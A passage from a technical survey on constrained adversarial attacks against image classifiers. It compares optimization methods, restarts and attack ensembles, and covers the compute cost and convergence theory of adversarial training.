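| Method | Work per step besides the gradient | Within the limits during the run? | Guarantee | Main settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, exact projection | one joint projection | yes | stationary point, if the loss is smooth | step length |
| Frank-Wolfe | one linear problem | yes | stationary point, if the loss is smooth | step rule |
| PGD with Dykstra | many single-ball projections | only after a final correction | same as PGD as the projection becomes exact | cycles, tolerance |
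| ADMM | one simple update per copy | each copy satisfies only its own limits | best solution for concave losses, stationary point in some other cases | $\rho$, penalty weights |
| Augmented Lagrangian | norms and multiplier updates | box only, in ALMA | nearby local solution, if inner problems are nearly solved | $\rho$, starting multipliers, schedules |
| Condat-Vũ | two projections | yes for the cap and box, no for limits handled by $v$ | best solution, for smooth concave losses | $\alpha$, $\beta$, penalty |
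| Homotopy | clip, threshold and step-length search | yes for the cap and box, with a price on the count | critical point for each fixed $\lambda$ | schedule for $\lambda$, limit on new entries |

When the constraints are a budget, a cap and the box, PGD and Frank-Wolfe are the obvious choices because they never leave the allowed set, have few settings, and add negligible computation. The other methods are useful mainly when a constraint has no fast projection or when the attacker wants the smallest successful perturbation.

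### Why the guarantees stop short of the worst perturbation

A stationary point can be a poor attack. In the single-pixel example, the loss $\delta^2$ has zero gradient at the clean image, so PGD and Frank-Wolfe never move if they start there, even though any change would raise the loss. The theorems that guarantee the best solution require a concave loss, but a ReLU network's loss is locally convex.

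A convex loss reaches its maximum at a corner of a set with flat faces. With an $\ell_1$ budget of 12 and an $\ell_\infty$ cap of 8/255, the allowed set for CIFAR-10 has more than $10^{600}$ corners, ignoring the limits on pixel values. For a linear model, sorting the gradient entries by magnitude finds the corner with the highest loss. A network's gradient changes across the set, so the corner chosen using the gradient at the clean image may not have the highest loss. Since even maximizing a quadratic loss is NP-hard, no fast method is likely to find the highest-loss corner every time.

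### Stopping rules, restarts and several attacks

Most attacks stop after a fixed number of steps. AutoAttack runs APGD for 100 steps from each of five starting points by default. Liang and colleagues ran APGD for 500 steps on 88 CIFAR-10 images and 1,000 steps on 85 ImageNet images. The step with the highest loss varied widely between images and usually came after the default limit. They thought even the longer runs might have been too short for some images.

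PyGRANSO instead stops when it meets set tolerances. If it reaches its maximum number of steps first, its stationarity estimate and constraint violation can be used to judge whether continuing might help. Liang and colleagues first ran 20 steps from each of ten starting points, to avoid spending time on poor ones. They continued from the perturbation with the highest loss among those that satisfied the constraints, or from the one with the smallest violation if none did. This main run had up to 400 steps.

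Restarts help when the attack's result depends on its starting point. If one run breaks an image with probability 0.2, five independent runs all fail with probability 0.33, and twenty with probability 0.01. If no starting point leads the attack to a misclassification, restarts do not help, and finding one requires a different attack or loss. On ImageNet-100 with an l-infinity radius of 0.016, APGD left 46.8% accuracy with cross-entropy and 47.5% with a margin loss. Accuracy was 45.2% when an image counted as broken if either version succeeded, and adding PyGRANSO's results lowered this only to 45.1%.

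Scionis and colleagues treat the choice of attacks as a problem of allocating queries (forward or backward passes). They start with none allocated and repeatedly give more to whichever attack improves the pooled result most per query. For l1, the 12,000-query version uses 9,300 queries on restarts, mostly of a minimum-norm version of APGD. For comparison, a single 50-step run takes about 100 queries, and AutoAttack uses up to 7,566.

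More queries helped, but how much depended on the norm. The l1 ensemble matched or beat AutoAttack on all 13 test defences with 12,000 queries, but on only 8 with 4,000. The l2 ensemble did so on 12 with 4,000 queries. These comparisons use the best perturbations found across all attacks in the pool as the reference, so the distance to the true worst case is unknown.

The ensembles cover single norms, but the approach would extend to a budget combined with a cap, because the two together define a single norm. Pooling attacks under a joint constraint also requires keeping only candidates that satisfy every limit. If a method can leave the allowed set, the attacker has to project each promising candidate back onto it and run the network again, because the projection may undo the misclassification. Shirian and Vadaei checked all the perturbations in their main comparison and found no violations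 beyond rounding errors below $10^{-7}$.

### The cost of training

Adversarial training repeats the attack for every example in every epoch. Each of the $K$ attack steps requires a forward and a backward pass, which together take about as much compute as two forward passes. The ordinary training step that follows takes about as much as three, because it also computes the gradient with respect to the weights. The total is about $2K+3$ forward passes per example, or 7.7 times ordinary training when $K=10$. If the software also computes the unneeded weight gradients during the attack, the factor rises to 11.

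For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, ten inner steps take about $6\times10^{14}$ multiplications per epoch. The exact joint projections add about 0.04%, so training against a budget and a cap should cost almost the same as training against one ball. Training against a union can cost much more, because some methods run a separate attack for every norm. Croce and Hein timed these methods while fine-tuning an l-infinity-trained network for three epochs:

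| Method | Time per epoch | Union accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| l-infinity training | 151 s | 7.7% (before fine-tuning) |
| E-AT | 160 s | 42.2% |
| SAT | 161 s | 41.0% |
| MSD | 306 s | 42.6% |
| MAX | 466 s | 42.2% |
| AVG | 479 s | 40.6% |

Training time is roughly proportional to the number of passes through the network. MAX and AVG run three attacks and take about three times as long as single-norm training. MSD tries three moves per step but computes only one gradient, so it needs four passes per step instead of two and takes twice as long as single-norm training. E-AT took about a third as long as MAX, eight minutes instead of 23 for the three epochs, and the differences in accuracy between E-AT, MSD and MAX are within the variation between runs.

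### Convergence of adversarial training

The guarantee from the previous section for losses that are convex in the weights also gives a rate. Suppose every attack comes within $\eta$ of the worst loss and no gradient is longer than $G$. For any comparison weights $\theta'$ at distance $r$ from the starting weights, $T$ steps of a suitable fixed size reach some $\theta_t$ with

$$\phi(\theta_t)\ \le\ \phi(\theta') + \eta + \frac{rG}{\sqrt T},$$

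where $\phi$ is the worst-case loss. This covers linear models with any closed and bounded set of perturbations, including a joint constraint. More training steps can't remove $\eta$, which depends only on the attack.

Feng and Paudice (2026) study linear logistic regression against a single l-infinity ball, where the attack has an exact formula, in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*. They assume that some linear classifier correctly labels every allowed perturbation of the training data. Gradient descent with any fixed step size then converges in direction to the classifier with the largest robust margin, and the error shrinks as $\ln\ln t/\ln t$. Earlier work required step sizes exponentially small in the dimension and proved a slower rate.

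The new rate is still extremely slow, but no faster rate holds in general. One example has two training points, $(0.5, 0.25)$ and $(0.5, 0.5)$, with the same label and an attack radius of 0.25. The best direction is $(1,0)$. If the limiting formula already held at these step counts, the error would be about 0.19 after a million steps and 0.12 after a trillion.

The worst-case loss falls roughly as $1/t$ on any one dataset, but the constant can be arbitrarily large. For every attack radius and every number of steps, Feng and Paudice construct a dataset on which the loss after that many steps still exceeds its minimum by an amount that depends only on the radius. The loss also rises at infinitely many steps. In ordinary logistic regression, by contrast, large steps eventually lead to a steady decrease and can speed up training. The result is consistent with the general convex bound, because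 that bound depends on the distance $r$ to good weights, which can be arbitrarily large.

Most of the paper's results extend to other lp balls, but the result that no uniform rate exists relies on the l-infinity norm. The result on the direction of convergence may also extend to perturbations constrained by both a budget and a cap, but the paper doesn't treat that case.

For neural networks, the paper's evidence is mainly experimental. It tracks sharpness, the largest curvature of the loss with respect to the weights, with the adversarial examples held fixed. In ordinary training with step size $s$, sharpness rises to about $2/s$ and stays near it. In adversarial training, it rose at first, then oscillated and fell well below $2/s$. This pattern held across several architectures, datasets and attacks, and a small min-max model reproduced it. The paper does not prove that adversarial training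 of a deep network converges.
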